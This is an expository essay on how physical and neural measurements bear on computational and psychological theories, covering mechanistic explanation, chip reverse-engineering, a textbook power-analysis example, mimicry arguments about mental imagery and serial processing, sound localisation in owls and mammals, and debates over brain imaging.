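Piccinini and the philosopher Carl Craver argued against explanatory autonomy in 2011. Psychologists often explain a capacity by dividing it into simpler ones, as when multiplication is divided into adding, counting down and checking for zero. Philosophers call this functional analysis. A mechanistic explanation also identifies the parts that do these things and describes how they fit together. In a post about the paper, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini called functional analyses "just elliptical mechanistic explanations", meaning that they describe the same mechanisms as neuroscience does but leave out some of the structure.

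Piccinini and Craver start from the fact that any capacity can be divided up in several ways. Multiplication, for example, can be divided into repeated additions, or into shifting digits and adding partial products. They argue that one division is correct for a particular system only if the system has components that do those jobs. If a functional analysis implies nothing about components, nothing distinguishes it from an arbitrary way of dividing up what the system can do. If it does imply that the system has certain components, it is a partial description of a mechanism, which a description of those components would complete.

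Weiskopf disputes both parts of this view. He denies that psychological models are mechanistic, because they don't specify where anything is. In a typical diagram of working memory, the boxes stand for components such as a store for sounds, and the arrows show which components exchange information. Moving a box on the page doesn't change the model. He borrows Herbert Simon's idea that we can group the parts of a complex system by how strongly they interact instead of by how close together they are. For example, a central bank affects commercial banks by setting the rate at which they borrow, and an economist can explain this without knowing where any of the banks are. Piccinini and Craver allow that a component may be spread out and hard to describe, but Weiskopf thinks that if they use the word this broadly, nearly every complex system will count as a mechanism and their claim will be uninteresting.

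Weiskopf also argues that a psychological model could be complete even if it were mechanistic. Researchers can add detail to a model by saying more about the processes it already contains, such as what code a memory store uses, or by explaining how the brain implements those processes. Psychologists can do the first in their own vocabulary, and Weiskopf regards the second as answering a separate question. A stone explains why a window broke even if nobody knows where the stone came from. If every explanation were only a sketch until someone had explained all of its parts, most explanations in neuroscience would be sketches too.

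In the comments on *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology*, Piccinini objected that mechanistic models can leave out many details, including spatial ones, and still be mechanistic. Another commenter pointed out that psychological models can't be wholly independent of space, since components have to be placed so that they can interact. A third wondered whether the two sides were partly arguing about a word.

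*Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* objects that Piccinini and Craver defend their claim about what functional analyses are with considerations about what such analyses ought to be. Aliya Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, agrees with Piccinini and Craver that leaving out structure does not make functional analysis a separate kind of explanation. But she thinks it may be separate because it depends on the structure of tasks in a way that mechanistic explanation does not.

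Physical methods are useful whichever side is right. If Piccinini and Craver are right, researchers need them to complete psychological explanations. If Weiskopf is right, psychological explanations can be complete without any neural detail, but researchers can still use neural evidence to find out which explanations are true. Piccinini and Craver argue that mechanistic details are crucial for sorting correct functional explanations from incorrect ones, and Weiskopf replies that he already accepts this as a point about evidence.

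The dispute matters when researchers look for a component and fail to find it. In a 2015 passage that Weiskopf quotes, Piccinini holds that if a system has no structures that carry out the tasks in an analysis, the analysis must be wrong. Weiskopf is more cautious. Psychologists distinguish memory for facts, events and one's own life, and they once expected to find each in its own part of the brain. Burianova and colleagues found that retrieving all three involves a shared network of areas. On a strict mechanistic view, this is some reason to think they are a single kind of memory. But if the brain can use the same areas in different ways, as some neuroscientists think, the three could still be separate kinds. The scans are evidence on either view, but how much they count against the psychological distinction depends on how closely one expects psychological and neural divisions to match.

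### One system at a time

The basic argument for physical methods needs no position on what makes an explanation complete:

1. Multiple realisability is a claim about types of system.
2. An investigator examines a particular system, which is in only one total physical state at any moment.
3. The system's computational states are physical states of that system. In a relay multiplier, register N holds 11 because some of its relays are open and others are closed, given how the rest of the machine uses them.
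4. So the system cannot go from one computational state to another without changing physically.
5. A measurement that is sensitive to this change can help to show which computational state the system is in.

Suppose P is the relay multiplier's total physical state and C is its computational state. Some rule f determines C from P, so that C = f(P). A transistor multiplier would have a different rule, g. Fodor's argument gives us reason to doubt that any simple physical rule covers every possible multiplier. But someone examining a relay multiplier needs only f, and usually only a small part of it. To learn something about C, they need a measurement whose readings are more likely for some values of C than for others.

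Fodor's token physicalism commits him to step 3. Someone who believed that a soul did part of the computing could reject it.

The argument still holds if a computational state has several physical forms within a system. Many different voltages can count as a 1, and an operating system may move a number from one part of memory to another. In both cases, several values of P give the same value of C. The investigator needs to know roughly which physical differences matter and needs the rule to stay the same long enough to use it. This can be hard in brains. As Bechtel notes, removing one area can change how other areas process information, so the rule that held before an injury may not hold after it.

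Step 5 also doesn't imply that any measurement will do. A thermometer on the outside of the relay multiplier might show whether the machine is switched on, but it isn't sensitive to the physical difference between N holding 11 and N holding 12.

### Physics as the theory of the instrument

This kind of research often draws on physical theory even when it tests a computational theory, because researchers may need physical theory to understand their instruments. Bechtel's example is positron emission tomography (PET), a method for measuring blood flow in the brain. Researchers inject a person with radioactive water, which the blood carries around the brain. As the water decays, it emits positrons. Each positron soon meets an electron, and the two annihilate each other, producing a pair of gamma rays that travel in opposite directions. Detectors around the head record an event only when two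 rays arrive at the same time, and a computer uses many such pairs to calculate where they came from.

Physics explains why two simultaneous flashes mean there was radioactive water somewhere on the line between the detectors. If a psychologist uses the scanner to test a theory of reading, that physics supports the measurement but isn't part of the theory.

Bechtel argues that scientists often trust an instrument without understanding how it works. The Golgi stain has been so useful because it makes only a few of the nerve cells in a sample visible, but a century after its introduction, nobody knew why it worked on so few. Brain imaging relied on the link between nerve cell activity and blood supply, but when Bechtel wrote, nobody knew how active cells increase their blood supply.

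According to Bechtel, researchers mostly judge a new technique by its results. They ask whether it gives a definite, repeatable pattern, whether it agrees with other techniques, and whether its results make sense given theories they already find plausible. When Adrian first recorded from the nerve of a hanging frog's leg in 1925, the signal was so irregular that it looked like an equipment fault. He noticed that the signal stopped when he laid the leg flat. Hanging the leg stretches its muscle, so he inferred that he was recording the nerve's response to stretch. He could rule out a fault without a complete theory of nerves or amplifiers, because an amplifier fault would probably not have depended on the leg's position.

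These checks have weaknesses. A new instrument is most valuable when it detects something no other instrument can, but then there is no other instrument to compare it with. And if scientists trust results partly because they fit a theory, those results are weaker evidence for that theory than they appear to be. So knowing the physics of an instrument still helps, even if it is not always necessary.

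### Reading an exponent from a power supply

Computer chips make it easier to see what physical theory contributes, because people designed them and what they compute is usually definite. Some chips in bank cards and other security devices raise a number to a secret power and give the remainder after dividing by a very large number. If that large number has hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to work out the secret power from the answers. In 1999, the cryptographers Paul Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun described how measuring the electricity a device uses can reveal such secrets.

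Suppose the secret power is 13. The chip could multiply by x twelve times, but a method called square-and-multiply is much quicker. It uses the binary digits of 13, which are 1101. The chip starts with x for the first digit. For each later digit, it squares the current result, and if the digit is 1, it also multiplies by x.

| Digit of 1101, from the left | Operations | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
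| 1 | None | x |
| 1 | Square, then multiply by x | x², then x³ |
| 0 | Square | x⁶ |
| 1 | Square, then multiply by x | x¹², then x¹³ |

If S stands for squaring and M for multiplying by x, the chip performs S M S S M. It also takes remainders to keep the numbers small, but this doesn't affect the order of these operations. An attacker can put a small resistor in the chip's power supply and record the voltage across it, which is proportional to the current. If squaring and multiplying draw different amounts of current or take different lengths of time, the recording will contain two shapes, A and B, in the order A B A A B.

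The attacker then works out which operation each shape represents. The chip can't be multiplying by x over and over, because that would produce only one shape. In square-and-multiply, the chip never multiplies by x twice in a row, because it always squares in between. Shape A appears twice in a row, so A must be squaring and B must be multiplying. Each squaring followed by a multiplication is a 1, and each squaring without one is a 0. This gives the digits 1, 0 and 1, which with the leading 1 make binary 1101, or 13.

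However, the recording also fits one other power, 11. Some chips go through the digits from the right, squaring x repeatedly to get x², x⁴ and x⁸ and multiplying the ones they need into a running product. A chip that works this way also performs S M S S M when the secret power is 11, since x¹¹ = x × x² × x⁸. The physical measurement therefore narrows an enormous number of possible powers to two. The attacker can then use behavioural evidence to decide between them, by calculating the answer for both powers on one known input and checking which matches the chip's output.

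Semiconductor theory explains why the recording contains any information. Transistors draw extra current when they switch, so the total current depends on what the circuits are doing. But semiconductor laws don't deal with exponents, and getting from A B A A B to 13 takes arithmetic and reasoning about algorithms. An attacker could do without the semiconductor theory by buying an identical chip, loading it with a known exponent and seeing what shapes appear in the recording.

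A designer can defeat this attack by making the chip multiply after every squaring and discard the results it doesn't need. The recording is then S M S M S M for every four-digit binary power, so it shows how many digits the power has but not which of them are 1. The 13 is still physically stored in the chip's memory, but this measurement can no longer distinguish it from other four-digit powers.

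### Constants in the Intel 8087

The Intel 8087, introduced in 1980, was an extra chip that did arithmetic for the processor in the original IBM PC. *Extracting ROM constants from the 8087 math coprocessor's die* (2020) describes how Shirriff opened one and photographed it through a microscope after the metal wiring had been removed. One area permanently stores numbers that the chip uses in its calculations. It is a grid of 134 rows and 21 columns, and at each point a transistor is either present or absent.

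Shirriff knew from semiconductor theory how to recognise a transistor and what it does. A transistor forms where one type of silicon crosses another. When the chip selects a transistor in this memory, the transistor pulls an output wire to a low voltage. If the transistor is missing, the wire stays high. Shirriff could therefore turn the photograph into a grid of marks and gaps, but he could not immediately tell whether a mark meant 1 or 0, or which marks belonged to the same number.

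Because the chip is very complex, he looked for numbers that made sense instead of tracing the circuits that read the memory, which could also have answered both questions. The 134 rows were twice the 67-bit width of the part of the chip that processes numbers, so he guessed that they held two sets of numbers. Taking alternate rows gave nonsense. Then he tried a repeating pattern in which one row belongs to the first set, the next two to the second, and the next one to the first again. With a transistor counting as 1, familiar numbers appeared, including pi, which begins 11.001001 in binary. A wrong reading would be very unlikely to produce the digits of pi.

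The photograph did not show where each number's binary point goes, because the memory holds only the digits. The chip must keep the point's position somewhere else. Halving a binary number only moves the point, so pi and pi/4 have the same digits. Both appear in Shirriff's list of 42 constants. He read one as pi because it was among the numbers that a user can load, and the other as pi/4 because it was in a group of arctangents, which the chip uses in trigonometry. A better microscope could not have helped him tell them apart, but tracing more of the chip might have.

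The arctangents also revealed an algorithm called CORDIC. The chip stores the sixteen arctangents this method needs, those of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. To find the tangent of an angle, CORDIC treats the angle as a sum of these smaller ones and rotates an arrow through each in turn. Rotating an arrow by the arctangent of 1/4 moves its tip from (x, y) to (x − y/4, y + x/4), apart from a change in length that doesn't affect the tangent. Dividing by 4 only requires shifting binary digits, so the chip can do nearly all the calculation by shifting and adding.

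For example, an arrow that starts at (1, 0) and rotates by the arctangent of 1/2 ends at (1, 0.5). Rotating it by the arctangent of 1/4 takes it to (0.875, 0.75). The tangent of the combined angle is 0.75 divided by 0.875, or about 0.857.

A published description of the chip confirms that it calculated tangents this way. The evidence for how it calculated logarithms is weaker. The memory contains fourteen logarithms that would suit a similar method, but Shirriff found no documentation for it and was puzzled that one number he expected was missing.

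### The missing entries in the Pentium

Intel's Pentium processor of 1993 became famous for getting some divisions wrong. It divided in base 4, using a table to find one digit of the answer at a time. Each digit could be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, and the negative digits let the chip correct an estimate that was slightly too high. The same method works in decimal. To divide 87 by 3, one can guess 3 for the tens digit, find that 3 × 30 = 90 is 3 too many, and use −1 for the next digit, which gives 30 − 1 = 29.

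The chip can correct only small errors. If p is what remains to be divided and d is the divisor, p/d must stay between −8/3 and 8/3. At each step, the chip chooses a digit q, subtracts q × d from p and multiplies the result by 4 to get the next p. The next p/d stays in range only if p/d − q is between −2/3 and 2/3. If p/d is 2.6, the right digit is 2, which leaves 0.6 and makes the next p/d 2.4. If the table wrongly gives 0, the next p/d is 10.4, which is too far out of range for the chip to correct.

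The table had 2,048 entries, one for each combination of seven bits from p and four bits from d. Intel announced in 1994 that five entries were missing because of an error in a script. Shirriff read the table from the transistors of a faulty chip and found that 16 entries contained 0 instead of 2. Five of them cause the wrong answers, and the other 11 have no effect.

To save space, Intel had built the table from 112 rows of transistors. Each row responded to a pattern of input bits and could fill many entries at once, in one case 64. Because the missing entries had no locations of their own to inspect, Shirriff worked out the logic of every row and calculated the whole table. So the contents of a representation can be recovered from hardware even when its parts have no separate locations.

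As with the 8087, Shirriff used semiconductor theory to identify the transistors and work out when each row would respond. The theory could not show that an entry was wrong, because the transistors worked as Intel had built them and a wrong 0 was electrically the same as a correct one. He needed the mathematics of division to show that the entry should have been a 2.

Years earlier, an engineer called Tim Coe had worked out the algorithm from the Pentium's wrong answers, without using physical methods. Another investigator had found 23 numbers whose reciprocals came out wrong, and Coe noticed that most of them fitted a formula whose powers of 2 suggested division in base 4. The errors affected only about one in 9 billion random divisions, which suggested an adder that sets its carries aside to deal with later. He built a simulation that made the same mistakes as the chip and used it to identify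 the faulty entries. His method needed wrong answers, so it would not have worked on a Pentium that always divided correctly.

Coe's method could not have revealed the other 11 missing entries, since they never affect an answer, but they help show what went wrong at Intel. All 16 gaps lie along the upper edge of the region that should contain 2, where Intel seems to have drawn the boundary 1/8 too low. Shirriff therefore thinks Intel made a mathematical mistake when generating the table, and he doubts that a script failed to copy a few entries. He hasn't seen Intel's program, but the pattern of gaps does fit his explanation better.

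## What behaviour alone cannot settle

Tim Coe needed wrong answers to work out the Pentium's division algorithm, because all correct algorithms give the same quotients. *Mimicry* occurs when two different internal processes produce the same observable behaviour. If the mimicry is perfect, repeating the experiment will never show which process the system uses. The investigator has to find a different behavioural experiment or examine the system's internals. In the 1970s, psychologists argued about how often mimicry would affect their own work, mostly because of a dispute about mental images.

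### Pictures and propositions

To remember how many windows their house has, many people picture each room and count. Both sides in the dispute accepted that people have such experiences, but disagreed about which representations underlie them. Stephen Kosslyn and Allan Paivio thought some of these representations had spatial properties and so worked somewhat like pictures. Zenon Pylyshyn and John Anderson thought the mind stored visual information as propositions, the same abstract format it used for information from language. A proposition is true or false and does not depend on any particular wording, so an English sentence and its French translation can express the same one.

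Kosslyn (1994), in *On Cognitive Neuroscience*, recalls trying to settle the question with response times. In experiments he began publishing in 1973, people took longer to shift their attention between parts of an imagined object when the parts were further apart. He took this to show that the image had spatial extent. Others replied that the mind might store the parts in a list and take longer to reach entries further down it, or that people were unconsciously imitating what they would do with a real object. Kosslyn found this frustrating, because theorists could always change their assumptions about the process to save their favourite representation.

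In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) tried to prove that a theory in which the mind stores images as pictures can always be made to predict the same behaviour as one in which it stores them as propositions. He had argued for propositions himself, but he thought the usual objections to pictures were no better than the evidence for them. One objection was that people who forget part of an image tend to lose a meaningful part, such as a lamp, and not an arbitrary corner. Anderson answered that the mind might store a scene as several overlapping pictures, each showing a meaningful part and linked to a verbal label, so that losing one picture would mean losing the lamp.

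### How one representation can stand in for another

Anderson divides what happens between a stimulus and a response into three processes. Encoding (E) turns a stimulus (S) into an internal representation, transformation (T) turns one representation into another, and decoding (D) turns a representation into a response. A psychologist with only behavioural evidence sees the stimulus, the response and the time between them.

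Suppose one model uses pictures, and a rule f turns each picture into a description from which the picture can be recovered. The reverse rule is f⁻¹. We can then build a rival model that uses only descriptions:

- E\* = fE (encode the stimulus as the description of the picture)
- T\* = fTf⁻¹ (recover the picture, transform it, and describe the result)
- D\* = Df⁻¹ (recover the picture and respond as the first model would)

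The operations in each formula apply from right to left. Given the same stimulus S, the second model responds with Df⁻¹fTf⁻¹fE(S). Each f⁻¹f cancels, leaving DTE(S), which is the first model's response. Block's decimal and binary multipliers have this relationship, with f as the conversion from decimal to binary.

The construction doesn't work for every pair of representations. Anderson requires f to give each picture a different description, and both f and its inverse must be computable. The two encodings must also correspond, so that the description of a stimulus is always the one that f assigns to its picture. He calls this "preservation of internal distinctions". For example, if a picture shows how far a letter is tilted and the description says only that it is an R, nothing can recover the tilt from the description. Anderson assumed psychologists generally accepted that propositions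 could capture all the information in a picture.

Each step of the second model must also take as long as the matching step in the first, or the response times will differ. If the second model has to convert descriptions into pictures and back, its parts must work faster to make up for the extra steps. Anderson's proof therefore assumes that the hardware can run that fast. He allowed that knowledge of the brain might rule this out, but did not think anyone had such knowledge.

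Anderson illustrated the argument with an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, in which people saw a tilted letter and had to say whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. They generally took longer when the letter was further from upright. In a picture model, the mind stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, rotates it in small steps until it is upright, and compares it with a stored letter. In Anderson's propositional model, the mind has a list of statements about the letter's lines, including their lengths and orientation angles.

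Rotation changes only the angles that give the letter's orientation, so the second model can change those numbers directly. It doesn't have to draw the letter from the list, rotate the drawing and list its lines again, as a literal reading of fTf⁻¹ would require. If a letter is tilted by 60 degrees and each step covers 10, the first model rotates a grid six times, while the second changes 60 to 50, then 40, and so on down to 0. If each step takes the same time in both models, they predict the same response times. Anderson thought that assuming an angle changes slowly in small steps was no more arbitrary than assuming a picture rotates that way.

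He concluded that without decisive physiological data, nobody could establish whether the representation was a picture or a proposition. Behavioural experiments could still rule out models, because most models make different predictions, and an experiment that refutes one model also refutes all its mimics. Since nobody had produced a single model that fitted all the results on imagery, he thought psychologists would do better to produce one than to argue over whether images were pictures.

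### The replies to Anderson

In *Distinguishing theories of representation* (circulated in 1978, published in 1979), Hayes-Roth accepted that Anderson had proved a theorem but denied that it supported his conclusions. Among other things, he rejected the assumption that a reversible rule like f connects the states of rival theories. He thought that differences in representation could change performance qualitatively, and that models with picture-like images differed from their rivals in this way. Anderson's conditions already exclude rivals without a reversible rule, so this objection leaves the theorem intact. But the theorem matters less if few of the theories psychologists want to compare meet those conditions.

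Pylyshyn also replied in 1979, though he shared Anderson's doubts about pictures. He returned to the subject nine years later in a talk, *Rules and Representations* (Pylyshyn, 1988), which calls two theories weakly equivalent if they describe mechanisms with the same inputs and outputs. Strong equivalence also requires them to describe the same internal steps. He thought psychologists cared about strong equivalence and already had evidence for it. He also thought any psychologist would prefer a theory in which response times follow from the number of operations to one that predicts the same times from an equation.

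According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Pylyshyn regards "relative complexity evidence" as the main type of evidence for choosing between computational theories. For example, someone with a stopwatch could tell an ordinary repeated-addition machine from an ordinary partial-products machine, because only the first slows down greatly when the multiplier is large.

But an engineer could make the partial-products machine wait before showing each answer, so that its times matched those of repeated addition. We can usually ignore this possibility, because few engineers would want such a delay. Still, engineers sometimes disguise a device's operations, as with the security chips that multiply after every squaring. Pylyshyn sensibly prefers the theory that explains the times, but this preference relies on an assumption about how the system came to be built.

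Anderson answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979). His earlier report had already addressed several similar objections. In it he wrote that fTf⁻¹ proves only that a mimic exists, and that a much simpler process might do the same job, as in the letter example. Another objection was that one theory had predicted a result while its rival had to change to fit it. Anderson replied that a representation predicts nothing without a process, so a successful prediction supports the two together. He accepted that psychologists should reject a model if its mimicry required many special assumptions, but he called simplicity "an unfortunately subjective concept".

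Anderson's theorem is correct, but it applies only where theorists can choose the process freely. Pylyshyn's reply gives them a good reason not to invent arbitrary processes. The reply is less useful against Anderson's letter model, in which response times also follow from the number of steps. To reject that model, we would need to know whether the brain rotates something like a grid or changes something like a list of angles. Piccinini relied on the same limit of behavioural evidence when he used facts about nerve cells to argue against a digital language of thought.

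### What could brain data add?

Anderson thought opening the brain would settle the matter if it gave a direct view of the representation. If researchers found a grid of activity on the brain's surface that matched the shape of an imagined object, he thought it would be unreasonable to keep doubting that the brain contained such a grid. But nobody had found one, and he didn't expect anyone to.

The brain data available in 1978 were much less direct. Damage to the right side of the brain often impaired spatial tasks, while damage to the left side was more likely to affect language. Supporters of images took this as evidence for two kinds of representation. Anderson replied that all the information could be propositional even if the procedures for spatial tasks were on the right and those for verbal tasks on the left.

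Kosslyn was more hopeful after he learned that monkeys have several visual areas laid out like maps, in which neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of what the animal sees. He reasoned that if such areas became active when people formed images with their eyes closed, and damage to them disrupted imagery, it would be much harder to explain imagery with lists. *The heterogeneity of mental representation* reviews later evidence and concludes that people do sometimes use picture-like representations. Pylyshyn was not persuaded, and wrote in *Is the "imagery debate" over?* that he saw little reason to expect brain imaging to show which psychological position was right.

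In *The Body of Evidence*, Hauk and Tschentscher (2013) explain that such disagreements can persist because a brain measurement, like a response time, reflects representations and processes together. Brain scans that measure blood oxygen also respond over several seconds, so if a motor area is active after someone reads the word "hammer", the activity could be part of understanding the word or come from imagining a hammer afterwards. Measurements of electrical activity can separate early from late responses, but even an early response might play no part in understanding. Brain data therefore rule out some models, but researchers still need some assumptions to choose between the rest.

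### One at a time or both at once

The psychologist James Townsend studied a question that seems easier than the one about images. When people have to check two letters on a screen and press a button after checking both, do they check the letters one at a time (serial processing) or both at once (parallel processing)? Townsend showed in the early 1970s that a serial process can mimic a parallel one by producing exactly the same times, even though one might expect parallel processing to be recognisable by its speed.

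Suppose both items start together and the times they take follow exponential distributions, so an unfinished item's chance of finishing in the next instant stays the same however long it has been running. Item 1 finishes at a rate of 3 per second and item 2 at a rate of 1 per second, so on average item 1 takes a third of a second and item 2 takes a second.

While both items are running, their combined finishing rate is 3 + 1 = 4 per second, so the first finish comes after 0.25 seconds on average. Item 1 finishes first on three-quarters of trials. The remaining item then continues at its own rate.

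| | Share of trials | Average time to first finish | Average further time | Average total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Item 1 finishes first | 0.75 | 0.25 s | 1 s | 1.25 s |
| Item 2 finishes first | 0.25 | 0.25 s | 0.333 s | 0.583 s |

The average over all trials is 0.75 × 1.25 + 0.25 × 0.583, or about 1.083 seconds.

Now suppose the person works on only one item at a time. They start with item 1 on three-quarters of trials and with item 2 on the rest. They process the first item at a rate of 4 per second, whichever it is. They then process the remaining item at its own rate, which is 3 per second for item 1 and 1 per second for item 2. Every number in the table stays the same, so the average is still 1.083 seconds. The entire distribution of finishing times is also the same for both processes. With either one, for instance, the person finishes both items within a second on about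 60% of trials.

Before the first item finishes, the parallel process is already working on the second. After a tenth of a second, both items are still running on about 67% of trials, whereas in the serial process the person never works on both at once. The second item's head start doesn't affect the finishing times because, with an exponential distribution, an item that has been running for a quarter of a second has as much time left on average as one that has just started. A recording of when work on each item began would distinguish the two processes.

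The serial process looks contrived because the person has to work on item 2 four times as fast when it comes first as when it comes second, and the chance of starting with item 1 has to be exactly 0.75. Someone who had to choose on this evidence alone could reasonably prefer the parallel process because it needs only two numbers. But we can build such a serial mimic for any two parallel rates, a and b. The person starts with item 1 with probability a/(a + b) and processes whichever item comes first at rate a + b.

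### Experiments that can separate them

Psychologists can learn more by asking people to respond to each item as soon as they finish it. This would not distinguish the two processes above, because they also match in which item finishes first and when. But it could identify some other serial processes. Suppose the first item to finish takes 0.1 seconds on average when it is item 1 and 0.5 seconds when it is item 2. Processing both items in parallel at constant rates could not produce this pattern, because the average time to the first finish would be the same whichever item finished first.

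Another method is to make each item harder separately, for example by printing one letter faintly. Suppose this cuts the rate for item 1 from 3 to 1 per second, and the rate for item 2 from 1 to one-third. For two items running in parallel, the average time to finish both is 1/a + 1/b − 1/(a + b). An ordinary serial process, in which each item takes the same time whatever its place in the order, has an average of 1/a + 1/b. The predictions are:

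| | Parallel | Ordinary serial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither item slowed | 1.083 s | 1.333 s |
| Item 1 slowed | 1.500 s | 2.000 s |
| Item 2 slowed | 3.033 s | 3.333 s |
| Both slowed | 3.250 s | 4.000 s |

In the serial process, the delays add up exactly. Slowing item 1 adds 0.667 seconds, slowing item 2 adds 2 seconds, and slowing both adds 2.667 seconds. In the parallel process, slowing item 1 adds 0.417 seconds and slowing item 2 adds 1.95 seconds. These delays sum to 2.367 seconds, but slowing both items adds only 2.167 seconds because some of the extra time for one overlaps with the extra time for the other.

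Townsend and Georgie Nozawa developed this approach in 1995 by comparing whole distributions of response times as well as averages. It relies on the assumption that each change affects only the item it is meant to affect. Without that assumption, the contrived serial process can still match the parallel one in all four conditions. To match it when item 1 is slow, the person would have to start with item 1 on only half of trials and process whichever item came first at a rate of 2. Printing the first letter faintly would therefore have to halve the person's speed on the second letter whenever they checked the second letter first. This is possible but odd, and most psychologists would want a reason to believe it.

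Anderson himself came to argue, in *Methodologies for studying human knowledge*, that researchers can discover mental algorithms only by studying how behaviour changes from one task to another. A model that mimics another on one task may need a different adjustment to mimic it on each new task, and each adjustment makes the model less plausible. Behavioural experiments can therefore rule out many rival models without ruling out all of them.

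### Locating a sound

Researchers studying hearing have learned things from recordings inside the brain that they had not learned from behaviour. A sound from the right reaches the right ear slightly before the left. In humans, the difference is at most about 700 microseconds (millionths of a second), and under good conditions people can detect a change of about 10 microseconds. The brain must somehow turn this time difference into a direction.

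In *A Place Theory of Sound Localization* (1948), the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress suggested how nerve cells might do it. Signals from the two ears travel along fibres towards a row of cells. Each cell fires most when signals from both ears arrive together. The fibres act as delay lines, because a signal takes longer to travel further. A simplified version with five cells would look like this, with all times in microseconds:

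| Cell | Delay from left ear | Delay from right ear | Time difference that makes it fire most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 200 | Right ear first by 200 |
| B | 50 | 150 | Right ear first by 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | None |
| D | 150 | 50 | Left ear first by 100 |
| E | 200 | 0 | Left ear first by 200 |

If a sound reaches the right ear 100 microseconds before the left, the extra 100 microseconds of delay on the right-hand fibre makes the two signals reach cell B together. The position of the most active cell in the row therefore represents the sound's direction.

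A brain could also work out the time difference with two large groups of cells, one on each side. Each group would fire more strongly the further a sound was towards the opposite side, and the brain would compare their activity. Suppose the left group fires 60 + 0.2x times per second and the right group 60 − 0.2x times, where x is the number of microseconds by which the right ear leads. If the rates are 80 and 40, the difference is 40, so x is 100. This scheme gives the same answer as the row of cells but represents the time difference as the difference between two firing rates.

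Either scheme could explain why people locate sounds more precisely in front of them than at the sides. The row could have more cells for small time differences, and the two groups could change their firing rates most steeply around a time difference of zero. As in Anderson's argument, a theorist can adjust the details of either scheme to produce the same behaviour.

Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi found strong evidence for Jeffress's scheme in the barn owl, which can catch mice in the dark by sound. In work published in 1988 and 1990, they recorded from a part of the owl's brainstem called the nucleus laminaris, where signals from the two ears first meet. Fibres from one ear enter it from above and those from the other ear from below. As they moved an electrode deeper, signals from one ear arrived later and signals from the other earlier. The delays covered a range similar to the time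 differences an owl's head produces, which reach roughly 200 microseconds. The cells also fired most when signals from the two ears arrived together, as Jeffress had proposed.

Many researchers expected mammals to work in the same way. In 2001, David McAlpine, Dan Jiang and Alan Palmer reported evidence against this from recordings in the midbrain of guinea pigs. If the animals had a Jeffress map, the time differences preferred by cells tuned to the same pitch should have been spread across the range that the head can produce. Instead, these cells tended to prefer similar differences, at about an eighth of a sound wave's cycle. For a 250-hertz tone, whose cycle lasts 4,000 microseconds, that is 500 microseconds. Estimates of the largest difference a guinea pig's head produces run from under 200 to just over 300 microseconds, so natural sounds would never make cells tuned to 250 hertz fire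 at their peak. But the cells' firing rates changed steeply around a time difference of zero, which would suit a comparison between two groups of cells.

Benedikt Grothe, McAlpine and colleagues found something similar in 2002 in the gerbil, whose head produces time differences of up to about 120 microseconds. They recorded from the medial superior olive, the part of a mammal's brainstem where signals from the two ears first meet, and many cells had their peaks outside that range. When they used a drug to block inhibition, the signals that make a cell less likely to fire, the peaks moved towards zero. This suggested that precisely timed inhibition helped to set the delays, which in Jeffress's scheme depend on the fibres alone.

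The owl result has held up well, but researchers still disagree about mammals. Recordings from cats had shown many peaks within the natural range, which fits a map better than the guinea pig results do. Nicol Harper and McAlpine offered a possible explanation in 2004. They calculated that a code with two groups works better for small heads and low pitches, while one with a spread of preferred differences works better for larger heads and higher pitches. Evidence about humans is mostly indirect, because researchers can rarely record from single cells in the human brainstem.

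The role of inhibition is also in doubt. Tom Franken and colleagues recorded from inside gerbil cells in 2015 and traced much of the delay to the cells' own electrical properties. Researchers also disagree about how the rest of the brain uses these signals. Dan Goodman, Victor Benichoux and Romain Brette found in simulations in 2013 that comparing the total activity of two groups worked poorly for realistic sounds, while methods that used differences among the cells within each group worked much better. So the mammalian brain may use neither a Jeffress map nor a simple comparison of two totals, even if its cells have the preferences that McAlpine and Grothe found.

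## What connects a physical measurement to a claim about computation

An electrode in an owl's brainstem records voltages, so Carr and Konishi's recordings support a map of time differences only if we assume that a cell which fires most at a particular time difference represents that difference. A *linking assumption* like this one connects a physical measurement to a claim about representations or computations. The attack on the security chip also assumed that squaring and multiplying produce different patterns in the chip's power use, but an attacker can check this on an identical chip. Nobody has an identical brain whose algorithm they already know, so psychologists have had to argue about which linking assumptions they may use.

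### Coltheart's challenge

Most of the argument is about functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen to show where the brain becomes more active during a task. In *What has functional neuroimaging told us about the mind (so far)?*, Coltheart (2006) challenged psychologists to name one imaging study whose data could distinguish between competing psychological theories.

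Roskies quotes the terms of Coltheart's challenge. Anyone who takes it up must start with two theories, A and B, stated purely in psychological language. A must predict some pattern of imaging data, B must predict that the pattern won't appear, and a study must show which prediction is right. Coltheart would accept data that made one theory more credible than the other, even if the data didn't prove it.

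Carlo Umiltà offered an example about attention. People can direct their attention deliberately, or something like a sudden flash can capture it. On one theory, a single cognitive system controls both kinds of attention, and on the other, each kind has its own system. Umiltà argued that imaging supported the second theory because the two kinds engage different brain networks. Coltheart replied that these were really theories about the brain, since nothing in Umiltà's paper would change if he wrote "brain system" instead of "cognitive system". Roskies compares this to complaining that a statement about whales is really about octopuses because one could swap the words.

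John Jonides and colleagues offered evidence for two separate memory systems: people use different parts of the brain to remember words and visual information for a few seconds. Coltheart answered that the two-system theory doesn't predict this. The theory would have survived if both tasks had activated the same areas, so he denied that the actual result supported it.

Page, in *What can't functional neuroimaging tell the cognitive psychologist?*, agreed with Coltheart and tried to explain why imaging had contributed so little. Researchers could measure body temperature during an experiment but rarely do, because theories of memory or reading make no predictions about it. Page thinks these theories usually make no predictions about the location of brain activity either. Suppose a colleague sends you a spreadsheet that lists the stages of producing a word in one column and the brain area for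 each stage in the next. The following day, the colleague sends a corrected version because the columns were misaligned. Page thinks the correction would teach you nothing new about how people produce words.

Coltheart applied this reasoning to his own work. He was a leading defender of the view that readers have two routes from print to speech, one that applies spelling rules and one that looks up whole words. Page points out that the two routes could be intermingled in the same tissue, so finding a single active area would not refute the theory. Coltheart therefore refused to count finding two areas as evidence for it.

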